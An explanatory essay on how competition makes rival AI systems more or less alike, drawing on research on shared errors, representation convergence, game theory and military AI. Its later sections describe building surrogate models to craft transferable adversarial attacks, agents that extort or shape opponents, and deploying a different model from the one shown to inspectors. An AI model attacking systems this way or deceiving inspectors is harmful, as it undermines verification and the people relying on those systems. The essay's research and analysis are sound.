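# How rivalry makes competing AI systems more alike or more different

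## How alike rival AI systems already are

States and companies that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) study one another's systems, and what they find affects what they build next. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, China, and OpenAI, in San Francisco, are two such companies. Each trains its own models with its own engineers, in a country whose government treats AI as a matter of national rivalry. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models from both companies for a two- or three-sentence description of a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. The answers from DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o shared whole phrases, including "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

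This kind of similarity can have several causes. One developer may have used the other system's answers to copy it. Both may have aimed at the same customers or the same tests. Developers who train language models on internet text using published methods may also end up with similar products even without competitors. A rough estimate of this baseline similarity is needed before attributing any of the likeness to competition.

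An arms race is a series of actions and reactions. One side acquires a weapon, the other changes its plans because of it, and the first side then responds to that change. Two countries that each spend more on AI every year for their own reasons are not yet in an arms race. A side can react by mirroring, which means building a system that reproduces the rival's or matches what it can do, or by countering, which means building a system or finding a tactic to defeat it. After Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany mirrored it by building battleships of the same type. Germany's use of submarines against British shipping in the First World War was countering. A software company is mirroring when it releases a coding assistant because its competitor has one, and an army is countering when it paints its vehicles in patterns that confuse the enemy's image-recognition software.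 One would expect mirroring to make rival systems converge, or become more alike in some stated respect, and countering to make them diverge, or become less alike. Whether two systems count as converging or diverging depends largely on which respect is chosen.

### What two systems can have in common

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, and computes an output, such as the next word or a label. How it computes the output depends on a set of adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. To train a model, the developer repeatedly runs it on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the gap. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then train it further to answer questions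 and follow instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models.

Between input and output, a model encodes each input as a long list of numbers, called a representation. If the model treats "cat" and "dog" as similar, their representations are close together, and the one for "carburettor" is further away.

Two systems can then resemble each other in at least six respects:

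| Respect | Two systems are alike when |
|---|---|
| Performance level | they do about equally well overall, whatever their particular strengths |
| Capability profile | they are relatively strong at the same tasks and relatively weak at the same tasks |
| Errors | they fail on the same inputs, or give the same wrong answer, more often than chance would produce (correlated errors) |
| Representations | their internal encodings place the same inputs close together |
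| Hardware | they run on the same kinds of chips |
| Values | their developers have trained them to favour and to refuse the same things |

Rival AI systems can become more alike in one respect without becoming more alike in others. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. They may have missed the same 50 questions, or each may have missed exactly the ones the other got right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from the point that equal accuracy is very weak evidence that two models have the same strengths. A company can also catch up with the leader's overall performance by becoming excellent at programming and neglecting the rest, which makes the two companies' capability profiles less alike. These profiles depend a good deal on which customers a company is after. An export ban can push two countries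 onto different chips while their engineers go on reading the same papers. A Chinese and an American model may refuse to discuss different political subjects and still fail the same physics questions.

### Performance level

Followers may close in on leaders even if nobody copies anybody. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, derive this from the diminishing returns to computing power. Their starting point is a formula fitted to earlier language models, which links the amount of computation *C* that goes into training to the model's loss *L*, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

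*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computation can bring the loss below 1.7. The exponent is small, so a tenfold increase in computation removes only about 30 per cent of the loss above that floor. Gundlach and colleagues then compare a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold annually. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The bigger spender pulls ahead at first. With the assumed growth rates, the gap peaks after a little more than three years and then narrows, because the bigger spender's growing budget buys smaller and smaller improvements.

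The evidence for this outside the formula is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best commercial models within a fixed price range with the best models at any price, and found that scores on a widely used knowledge benchmark converged quickly. When they used model size as a proxy for training cost, the data were inconclusive, and the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. Their argument also assumes that all developers train their models to predict the same fixed body of human writing, and they say they are unsure what happens once models learn from trial and error or from data that other models produce.

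They name one exception that applies directly to rivals. In a contest, each side gains by steering the other into unfamiliar situations. A tiny difference in average performance can then decide which side wins most of the time, as it does between two sprinters. So two systems could become nearly indistinguishable on ordinary text while one keeps beating the other.

### Representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim that AI systems are growing alike internally. It proposes that neural networks, the kind of model behind nearly all current AI, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their developers use different data and training goals. The name alludes to Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and the models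 are gradually recovering the reality behind them.

Two representations are hard to compare directly because the lists of numbers may differ in length, and the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth number in the other. Huh and colleagues instead took each item in a collection, found the few items that each model places closest to it, and counted how many of these neighbours the two models had in common. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share in common, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

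Huh and colleagues applied the measure to 78 vision models with varying designs, training goals and data, and grouped the models by how well they did on a battery of image tasks. The models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from each other. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models only pictures from Wikipedia and the language models only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models. But the best matches scored only about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with most of the differences still to explain.

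They had three reasons for expecting convergence:

- Every task a model has to perform rules out the representations that cannot support it. The more tasks and data developers add, the fewer representations are left.
- A larger model can express more possible solutions. If there is a best one, large models of different designs are more likely to reach it than small ones.
- Neural networks lean towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this leaning to grow with size.

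Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose a model learns by distinguishing pairs of things that occur close together from pairs picked at random. After enough training, the similarity it assigns to items *a* and *b* approaches the logarithm of *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*)), plus a constant. This ratio measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by coincidence. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one description, these frequencies are the same for pictures and words, so a model trained on either must end up with the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the argument holds only loosely, though Huh and colleagues found that fuller captions gave better alignment.

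These three pressures do not depend on rivalry, but competition could strengthen all of them, since companies that chase the same general-purpose market add tasks, data and computing power as fast as they can. Huh and colleagues do not expect convergence in systems built for one narrow purpose, which can take shortcuts that are useless elsewhere. Many military systems may be of that kind. They also saw less convergence in robotics, partly because data are scarce.

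*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several common similarity scores rise as models get bigger, even if the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, which is how many numbers each representation contains. When representations are wide and the test collection is small, even random numbers will appear to match somewhat, and this spurious match grows with the ratio of width to test items. The other cause is depth, which is how many successive layers a network uses to process its input. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, and the best of 900 scores will look high by chance alone.

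To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, recompute the whole score, including the choice of best match, and repeat this many times. Only the amount by which the real score exceeds the shuffled scores counts as similarity. They applied this to 204 pairs, each made up of one vision model and one language model. Two scores that compare the overall geometry of two representations correlated strongly with the quality of the language model before the correction (0.86 and 0.89), but much less afterwards (0.45 and 0.39). For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Better models therefore increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours do not match.

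This weakens Huh and colleagues' case less than it may seem to, because their main results rested on the nearest-neighbour score. The correction also helps explain the puzzling 0.16. Gröger and colleagues show that the score expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours and *n* the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, the setting they kept from the original work, that is about 0.01. A score of 0.16 therefore means that the two models share between one and two neighbours out of ten, while unrelated models would share about 0.1 on average. Picking the best layer raises the chance figure somewhat, but the likeness is still real, even though most of the neighbours differ.

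Other work from 2026 leaves even this reading unsettled. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the scores that survived the correction differ from the others in what they compare as well as in how local the comparison is, so the contrast is hard to interpret. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) includes examples in which a vision model and a language model find the same match in a small collection, but different and better matches in collections of a million and of 15 million items. If those examples are typical, some of the agreement came from having few candidates to choose from.

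*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but rejects, on philosophical grounds, the Platonic explanation that they converge on reality. An event in the world is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge towards it. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), part of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation, which becomes easier to find as the space of possible correlations expands. For someone who wants to predict or attack a rival's system, it makes little difference whether models converge on reality or only on each other. Spurious correlation is a more serious concern, because a coincidental match would be a poor guide to how the rival's system behaves.

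Representation scores are also harder to get than observations of behaviour, because computing them requires access to the internals of both models. Companies often withhold that access from outsiders, especially competitors.

### Errors

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. To see whether they are alike in other ways, researchers look at the questions the models get wrong.

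*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option on questions that both answer wrongly. It used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. In the larger group of models, pairs picked the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 13 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In the smaller group, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Agreement was above chance for every pair in the larger group and for 97.5 per cent of pairs in the smaller one.

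This similarity arises partly because models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, share more errors. More accurate models also share more errors, independently of company and design. In the group of 71, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than two average ones, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. In the group of 349, the two effects were closer, at 5 points for accuracy and nearly 7 for a shared company. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

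Goel and colleagues reached a similar result with a more careful measure. Two unrelated models with 90 per cent accuracy will both be right on 81 per cent of questions, so raw agreement makes strong models look alike. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), subtracts what accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

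Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each model's answer were drawn at random using the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the probability that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would both be right or would both choose the same wrong option. In a hypothetical example, two models that are each right 60 per cent of the time on ten-option questions would agree by chance on about 38 per cent of them. If they actually agree on 55 per cent, CAPA is 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means the models are no more alike than unrelated models, and 1 means they are identical.

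Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its band from other developers, so that families of related models would not distort the result. CAPA was higher in the more accurate bands. They looked briefly into why, but do not claim to have found the cause. Harder questions explained little of the trend. It was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions, and the one alternative architecture they examined did not seem to make models much more different.

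A weakness of both studies is that they calculate chance agreement by assuming that unrelated models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Test questions often contain one tempting wrong answer, which many people who had never met would also choose. Some of the measured agreement above chance must therefore come from the questions. This weakens the claim that models are alike in absolute terms more than the claim that better models are more alike, although better models may look more alike because the tempting mistakes are the only ones they still make. Multiple-choice tests also cover only a small part of what people use language models for. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so their numbers describe models several generations behind current ones.

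Shared errors show up when models are used to judge other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge others' written answers without access to the solutions, and every judge favoured models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model made by the American company Meta. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

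Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each pick a screening model at random and interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When the firms used real language models, around 20 per cent got none. Part of that is justified agreement about who suits the job. The rest resembles what economists call monoculture, in which many actors rely on the same system or near-identical ones, although these firms picked their models separately.

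### Answers to open questions

The experiment that produced the iPhone cases used requests with no right answer, so the responses could not be judged as errors. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models, using settings that allow a lot of randomness. A separate OpenAI model then turned each answer into a list of numbers, which the researchers used to compute the similarity of pairs of answers, with 1 as the maximum.

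Answers from different companies' models had average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with a Qwen model, so its answers were about as similar to its American competitor's as to its Chinese competitor's. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river. Jiang and colleagues could not determine why the answers were so similar. They suggest that companies may share sources of training data, or that one model's output may have ended up in another's training data.

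Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are the wrong baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a rough length. From answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, they picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs scored about 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them passed 0.8, the level that the original work took as a sign of convergence. Pairs of answers that one model gave to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity.

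The same floor can be used to compare models from different companies, although the sets of requests differ somewhat. The lowest average similarity between two models, 0.71, is then about what two different ideas would score anyway. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o average 0.81, which is clearly above the floor, but by about 0.1 rather than the 0.7 that the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the river result by having a language model read the answers and note what each compared time to. The river appeared in 90 per cent of the answers from those 43 models, and in 80 per cent of a fresh set from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The original experiment included no human answers, so it can't show whether the models are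 more uniform than human writers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but didn't use them, because they suspected that most came from language models. Kim and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks were much closer to each other than different people's were.

How alike the answers are also depends on the wording of the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on their 15 models. One told the model to play a poet who avoids clichés. Another told it to think of the metaphor that most language models would produce and then choose a different approach, which is roughly what a developer who wanted to stand apart from competitors would ask for. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of classifiable answers to about 35 per cent, but the number of distinct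 ideas did not rise by more than chance could explain. Most of the added variety was among answers from the same model. The distance between different models' typical answers grew less than the variety within each model, and by one of the three measures it did not grow at all.

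## The argument that rivals will make their systems differ

A company that sells a writing assistant loses little if a competitor's model also compares time to a river. An army has more to lose if its image-recognition system makes the same mistakes as the enemy's, because the enemy can then look for those mistakes in its own laboratory. Some developers may therefore want their systems to differ from a rival's. The reasoning has three premises:

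1. A rival gains from predicting how a system will behave, or from finding inputs that make it fail.
2. Similarity makes this cheaper, because the rival can experiment on its own system and expect the results to carry over.
3. Making a system different costs its owner less than the losses that the difference prevents.

If all three are true, each side should deliberately make its system unlike the other's. The full argument is a reconstruction. Various writers have stated parts of it, usually while arguing for something else.

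Gundlach and colleagues come close to this argument when they make an exception for contests, in which each side looks for situations unfamiliar to the other. They think a competitor with exponentially growing computing power might keep extending its lead over its rivals, at least until play is so near perfect that more computing power again adds little. But they are describing a growing gap in performance, and they do not claim that anyone would choose a different design in order to be unfamiliar to rivals.

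*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) shows the danger of similarity more clearly. A Rashomon set is the collection of models that do nearly as well as the best one on a task, and its members can still disagree about individual cases. An attack that fools one model fails against any other that disagrees with it on the attacked inputs, but works against a model that mimics its decisions. This also suggests that a developer could make its system different by picking another member of the set, with almost no loss of accuracy. It is less clear how much accuracy a developer would lose with large language models. The more accurate ones share more of their errors, so a developer who wants a model that is both excellent and unusual may have few to choose from.

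The most explicit calls for separation concern military AI. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that armed forces open new routes of attack on their own systems and connected infrastructure when they use foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies and governments build more specific products. It adds that insulating military AI from commercial models may be necessary. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, says more firmly in its summary of the work that separate military systems "will be necessary". Elbaum, in *Pentagon's AI Advantage Eroded by Publicly Available Frontier Models*, argues that adversaries do not need to break into American defence systems if they can study the public models on which those systems are built.

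These are arguments for moving away from a shared commercial product, which is not quite the same as moving away from the rival. Two armies could both abandon commercial models and end up with similar military ones. Military systems may also become different for reasons unrelated to predictability. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) describes a handful of companies, run or financed by veterans, that want models that have a basic understanding of war, do not present weak guesses confidently, and keep working when an adversary cuts the connection. Someone who saw only the finished systems could easily mistake the resulting differences for deliberate divergence.

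Competition between firms can have a similar effect. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites earlier work in which competition encourages developers to differentiate, and other work in which it doesn't necessarily increase diversity. But a firm that differentiates is trying to win the customers its competitors serve badly, and it can do that while being perfectly predictable.

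### A game with two designs

An invented example shows what the argument requires. A defender must choose between two designs, A and B, for a system that recognises incoming drones. A is worth 1 more than B. An attacker has time to prepare against only one design and must start before learning which one the defender uses. If the preparation matches the design, the defender loses 4 and the attacker gains 4. The table gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

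| | Attacker prepares for A | Attacker prepares for B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender uses A | −3, 4 | 1, 0 |
| Defender uses B | 0, 0 | −4, 4 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender always uses A, the attacker prepares for A, and the defender would then do better with B. The same happens in reverse if the defender always uses B.

That leaves mixed strategies, in which each side chooses at random with set probabilities so that its opponent cannot predict the choice. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing only its own. A side will randomise only if its two options do equally well on average, since otherwise it would take the better one.

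Let *p* be the probability that the defender uses A. The attacker expects 4*p* from preparing for A and 4(1 − *p*) from preparing for B. These are equal when *p* = 1/2.

Let *q* be the probability that the attacker prepares for A. The defender expects 1 − 4*q* from using A and −4(1 − *q*) from using B. These are equal when *q* = 5/8.

So the defender uses the worse design half the time. Its average payoff is −1.5, compared with −3 if it always used A and the attacker knew this.

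As long as A's advantage is smaller than the loss from a match, it changes how often the attacker prepares for A but not how often the defender uses A. If A is worth *d* more than B and a match reduces the defender's payoff by *L*, the attacker prepares for A with probability 1/2 + *d*/(2*L*), which reaches 1 when *d* equals *L*. Suppose A is worth 6 more than B and a match still reduces the payoff by 4. A defender who uses A gets 2 even if attacked every time, while one who uses B gets 0 even if never attacked. The defender therefore always picks A, the attacker always prepares for A, and the divergence disappears.

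A government could follow such a strategy without tossing a coin, by equipping half its units with each design, so that any one preparation works against only half of them. But this variety is within one side's forces, and nothing in the game so far depends on which design the attacker uses.

Now suppose that the attacker also runs A. It can practise against A with no loss of payoff, but studying B lowers its payoff by 1. The attacker's two options are equally good when 4*p* = 4(1 − *p*) − 1, which gives *p* = 3/8, so the defender uses B, the worse design, five times out of eight. If studying B lowered the attacker's payoff by more than 4, the attacker would never do it, and the defender would always use B, avoiding the better design because the attacker has it.

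### Guessing what the rival expects

The defender in this game has to think about what the attacker expects, and the attacker has to think about what the defender thinks the attacker expects. In principle, this reasoning could go on forever. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) examines how many steps of it people actually take.

Their main example is the beauty contest, named after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers guess which faces other readers will find prettiest. In the laboratory version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who does not think about the other players picks at random, which gives 50 on average. Someone who expects this picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33. Repeating this reasoning gives 22 and then 15, and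 after *k* steps the number is 50 × (2/3)^*k*. The only equilibrium is zero, but the average in experiments is typically between 20 and 35.

In that formula, every player believes the others are exactly one step behind. Camerer and colleagues instead assume that a player who takes *k* steps expects a mix of all the players who take fewer steps, in their true proportions, and ignores the possibility that others take *k* or more. The share of players who take *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution, *f*(*k*) = *e*^(−*τ*) *τ*^*k* / *k*!, where *τ* is the average number of steps. With an average of 1.5, about 22 per cent of players take no steps, 33 per cent take one, 25 per cent take two, and 19 per cent take three or more. A two-step player then guesses 27 instead of 22, because they expect some of the others to choose at random.

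Averages of between 1 and 2 steps of reasoning fitted the results of nearly 100 games. Camerer and colleagues give two reasons why players stop so early. Each further step puts more strain on working memory and brings less benefit than the one before. A player who takes ten steps has almost the same picture of the opponents as one who takes eleven, so both make the same choice and earn the same.

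The stopping point varies. In the beauty contest, Camerer and colleagues estimated an average of 1 step for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Their estimate roughly doubled when the prize was four times as high. When the same group plays repeatedly, its average guess moves close to zero. Governments that have watched each other for decades, with trained analysts and a great deal at stake, may therefore be closer to equilibrium than people who play a game once for a few dollars.

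Depth of reasoning makes a large difference in the two-design game. In its original version, where neither design costs more to prepare against, the cognitive hierarchy model works out as follows:

- Players who take no steps choose at random.
- A one-step defender expects random preparation and takes A, because it is worth more. A one-step attacker expects a random defender and has no reason to prefer either design.
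- A two-step attacker expects to meet A more often than B, and prepares for A. A two-step defender still expects attackers to be evenly split, and takes A.
- A three-step defender expects about 66 per cent of attackers to prepare for A. That is just above the 5/8 at which B becomes the better choice, so this defender switches to B.

If defenders think an average of 1.5 steps ahead, they use B about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in equilibrium, and some of that 30 per cent comes from defenders who choose at random without thinking about the attacker. If the average is three steps, as Camerer and colleagues estimated for one group of students at the California Institute of Technology, B rises to about 60 per cent. The same payoffs can therefore produce much more or much less deliberate divergence, depending on how far ahead defenders think.

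Some evidence suggests that people avoid an unattractive option even when equilibrium theory requires them to choose it. In one game that Camerer and colleagues took from another experiment, one player should, about two-thirds of the time, choose an option that never pays more than zero. People chose it 28 per cent of the time. Camerer and colleagues' own model predicted 50 per cent, which was closer but still far too high. Across 22 games with mixed equilibria, their model did only a little better than equilibrium theory.

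Thinking further ahead than the rival does not always help either. If the defender takes A because A is better, an attacker who expects a more cunning choice will prepare for B and miss. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests four language models for reasoning up to ten steps deep, warns that a more sophisticated agent can exploit a less sophisticated one. In a game like this one, it can do so only if it correctly judges how few steps ahead the other agent is thinking.

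### Learning that anticipates the opponent's learning

AI systems that learn from experience face the same problem in another form, because the opponent is learning too. Around 2017, the usual approach was to train each agent as if the other's behaviour were fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed a method, LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how its own behaviour will change the other's.

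Write *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ for the adjustable numbers that determine how the two agents play, and *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂) for the first agent's expected payoff. An ordinary learner takes *θ*₂ as given and adjusts *θ*₁ slightly in whichever direction raises *V*₁. A LOLA agent works with

*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂),

where Δ*θ*₂ is the adjustment that the opponent would make next if it were an ordinary learner. That adjustment depends on how the first agent plays. The LOLA agent can therefore choose its play partly to steer the opponent's learning.

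Foerster and colleagues tried this on matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. This is essentially the two-design game with A and B equally good. Pairs of ordinary learners never settled on the equilibrium. They drifted into nearly fixed patterns that were easy to exploit, and their payoffs fluctuated. With exact calculations, pairs of LOLA agents played heads half the time in 98.8 per cent of cases. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent foresees that leaning towards heads may win more now but will make it easier to beat after the opponent's next adjustment.

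They also used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player received −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. Ordinary learners mostly defected and averaged −1.98. LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by learning tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then repeating the opponent's last move.

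An agent could also anticipate an opponent that is using LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each, but when one switched to this deeper method, it earned −1.17 and the other earned −1.14. An ordinary learner gained by switching to LOLA, but there was no incentive to go beyond LOLA, at least in this game and among methods that learn by small adjustments. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an opponent that searched more widely for weaknesses could exploit LOLA.

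In both games, the agents that anticipated each other ended up following the same kind of rule, which was coin-tossing in matching pennies and tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Coin-tossing made them hard to predict, but their designs did not differ. This is weak evidence about real rivals, because both agents used the same algorithm and had equal resources.

*COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is also inconsistent. Each agent assumes that the other is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. Each therefore tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it, which researchers have called "arrogant" behaviour. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adds that LOLA requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule and accounts only for immediate effects. Later methods remove some of these assumptions.

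In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas without an explicit model of how the opponent learns. Half the games were against another learning agent and half against a simple program with a randomly chosen, fixed strategy. The agents had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its moves.

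These agents learned to cooperate through mutual extortion. To do well against the fixed programs, an agent has to adapt to its opponent during the game. This makes it vulnerable to extortion, because an opponent can reward and punish it so that its best response is to cooperate while the opponent takes the larger share. When both agents had learned to extort, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The agents ended up defecting if Weis and colleagues told them whom they were playing or trained them only against other learners.

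The extortion stage matters most for the argument about divergence. An agent that responds well to everything its rival does is predictable in that respect. Changing a system's design would not help much if the rival can still rely on how the system adapts.

### Secrecy and known differences

A defender who can hide how its system works may not need a different one. In the two-design game, the attacker has to prepare without knowing which design is in use. If the attacker could find out first, the defender would get −3 from A and −4 from B, so it would always choose A. Hiding the choice is worth 1.5 to the defender.

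That changes if the unfamiliar design is hard to study. When the attacker already runs A, the defender can use B openly, provided that learning to attack B takes more effort than the attacker's gain of 4 would justify. But the attacker only has to learn this once. It can build a surrogate model, a stand-in to practise on, and after that B is no harder to attack than A. The defender would then have to change again, so it should consider the effort of staying different over the years, which may be much greater than the effort of the first change.

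According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a developer with several near-best models can respond to a successful attack by switching to one that fails on different inputs, even without identifying the attack. But this diversity can also put the privacy of the training data at risk.

Secrecy also has limits, because an attack developed on the attacker's own system may work on the hidden one if the two are similar. The degree to which this happens is called transferability, and researchers can measure it. Models from companies with no known connection often make the same mistakes, so a company's secret design can resemble its rivals' designs without the company knowing.

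Agents also reveal information through their behaviour, so keeping their parameters secret makes them harder to model, but not impossible. Foerster and colleagues tested this in a game in which two agents, one red and one blue, collect coins. Each coin is worth one point to whoever picks it up, but the other agent loses two points if the coin is its colour. LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters picked their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. When they had to estimate those parameters from the other's moves, the figure fell to about 60 per cent, though they still did better than ordinary learners, which took coins of either colour.

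### When it pays to be readable

In the two-design game, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains from a match. But rivals often share some interests too. Two states may each want to win a war but also to avoid starting one by accident, and then each may benefit if the other can predict what its system will do.

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma shows how this can work. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players who choose independently both defect and get 1 each.

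In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable, even though the game has only one round.

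CliqueBot gives rivals a reason to be identical, contrary to the argument for divergence. It is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment that doesn't change its behavior.

More flexible programs examine what the opponent will do, regardless of how its code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses one called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

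Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough. This is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. If a proof of mutual cooperation existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement "if there is a proof that they cooperate, they cooperate" is provable. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, whenever a statement of this form is provable, its conclusion is provable too. The 2016 work adapted the theorem to programs that can only search for proofs of limited length.

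*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another solution, a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent, cooperating only if the simulated opponent does. When two of these programs meet, the simulated opponent may run a simulation of its own, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright, which ends the chain and leads each program before it to cooperate, including the two real players.

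Tennenholtz proved that readable programs can sustain any possible outcome in which each player gets more than it could secure against an opponent determined to hurt it. Some of these outcomes are quite unequal, so readable programs do not guarantee a fair result. The players still have to settle on one of these outcomes.

Rivals can rarely read each other completely, so Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency, where a program knows only the probability that it is facing each possible program. Someone who can question a model but not inspect its parameters is in roughly this position, as is someone who knows only which company made it. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a simulated population where the more successful programs spread.

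This does not apply to contests of pure conflict. If the attacker can read the defender's program in the two-design game, the defender's best option is a program that tosses a coin and hides the result from the attacker. Two states might therefore have good reason to make their systems' targeting methods hard to predict, while letting each other verify that the systems will not fire first.

Verification is the difficult part. The results on program equilibrium assume that the program a player reads is the one that will run, and that its owner cannot replace it afterwards. A rival could show inspectors one model and deploy another. Even with honest access, nobody can currently prove much about how a large neural network will behave by examining its parameters, so a real inspector would have something closer to Duclaux and colleagues' partial transparency than to the proofs DupocBot relies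 on. Governments also have less exact ways to show what they will do, including talks.

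## Building a stand-in for the rival's system in order to fool it

The case for making rival systems differ depends on an attacker being able to practise on one system and use the results against another. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in image recognition, using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misjudge them. In one well-known demonstration, a pattern on a 3D-printed turtle led a computer vision program to label the turtle a rifle.

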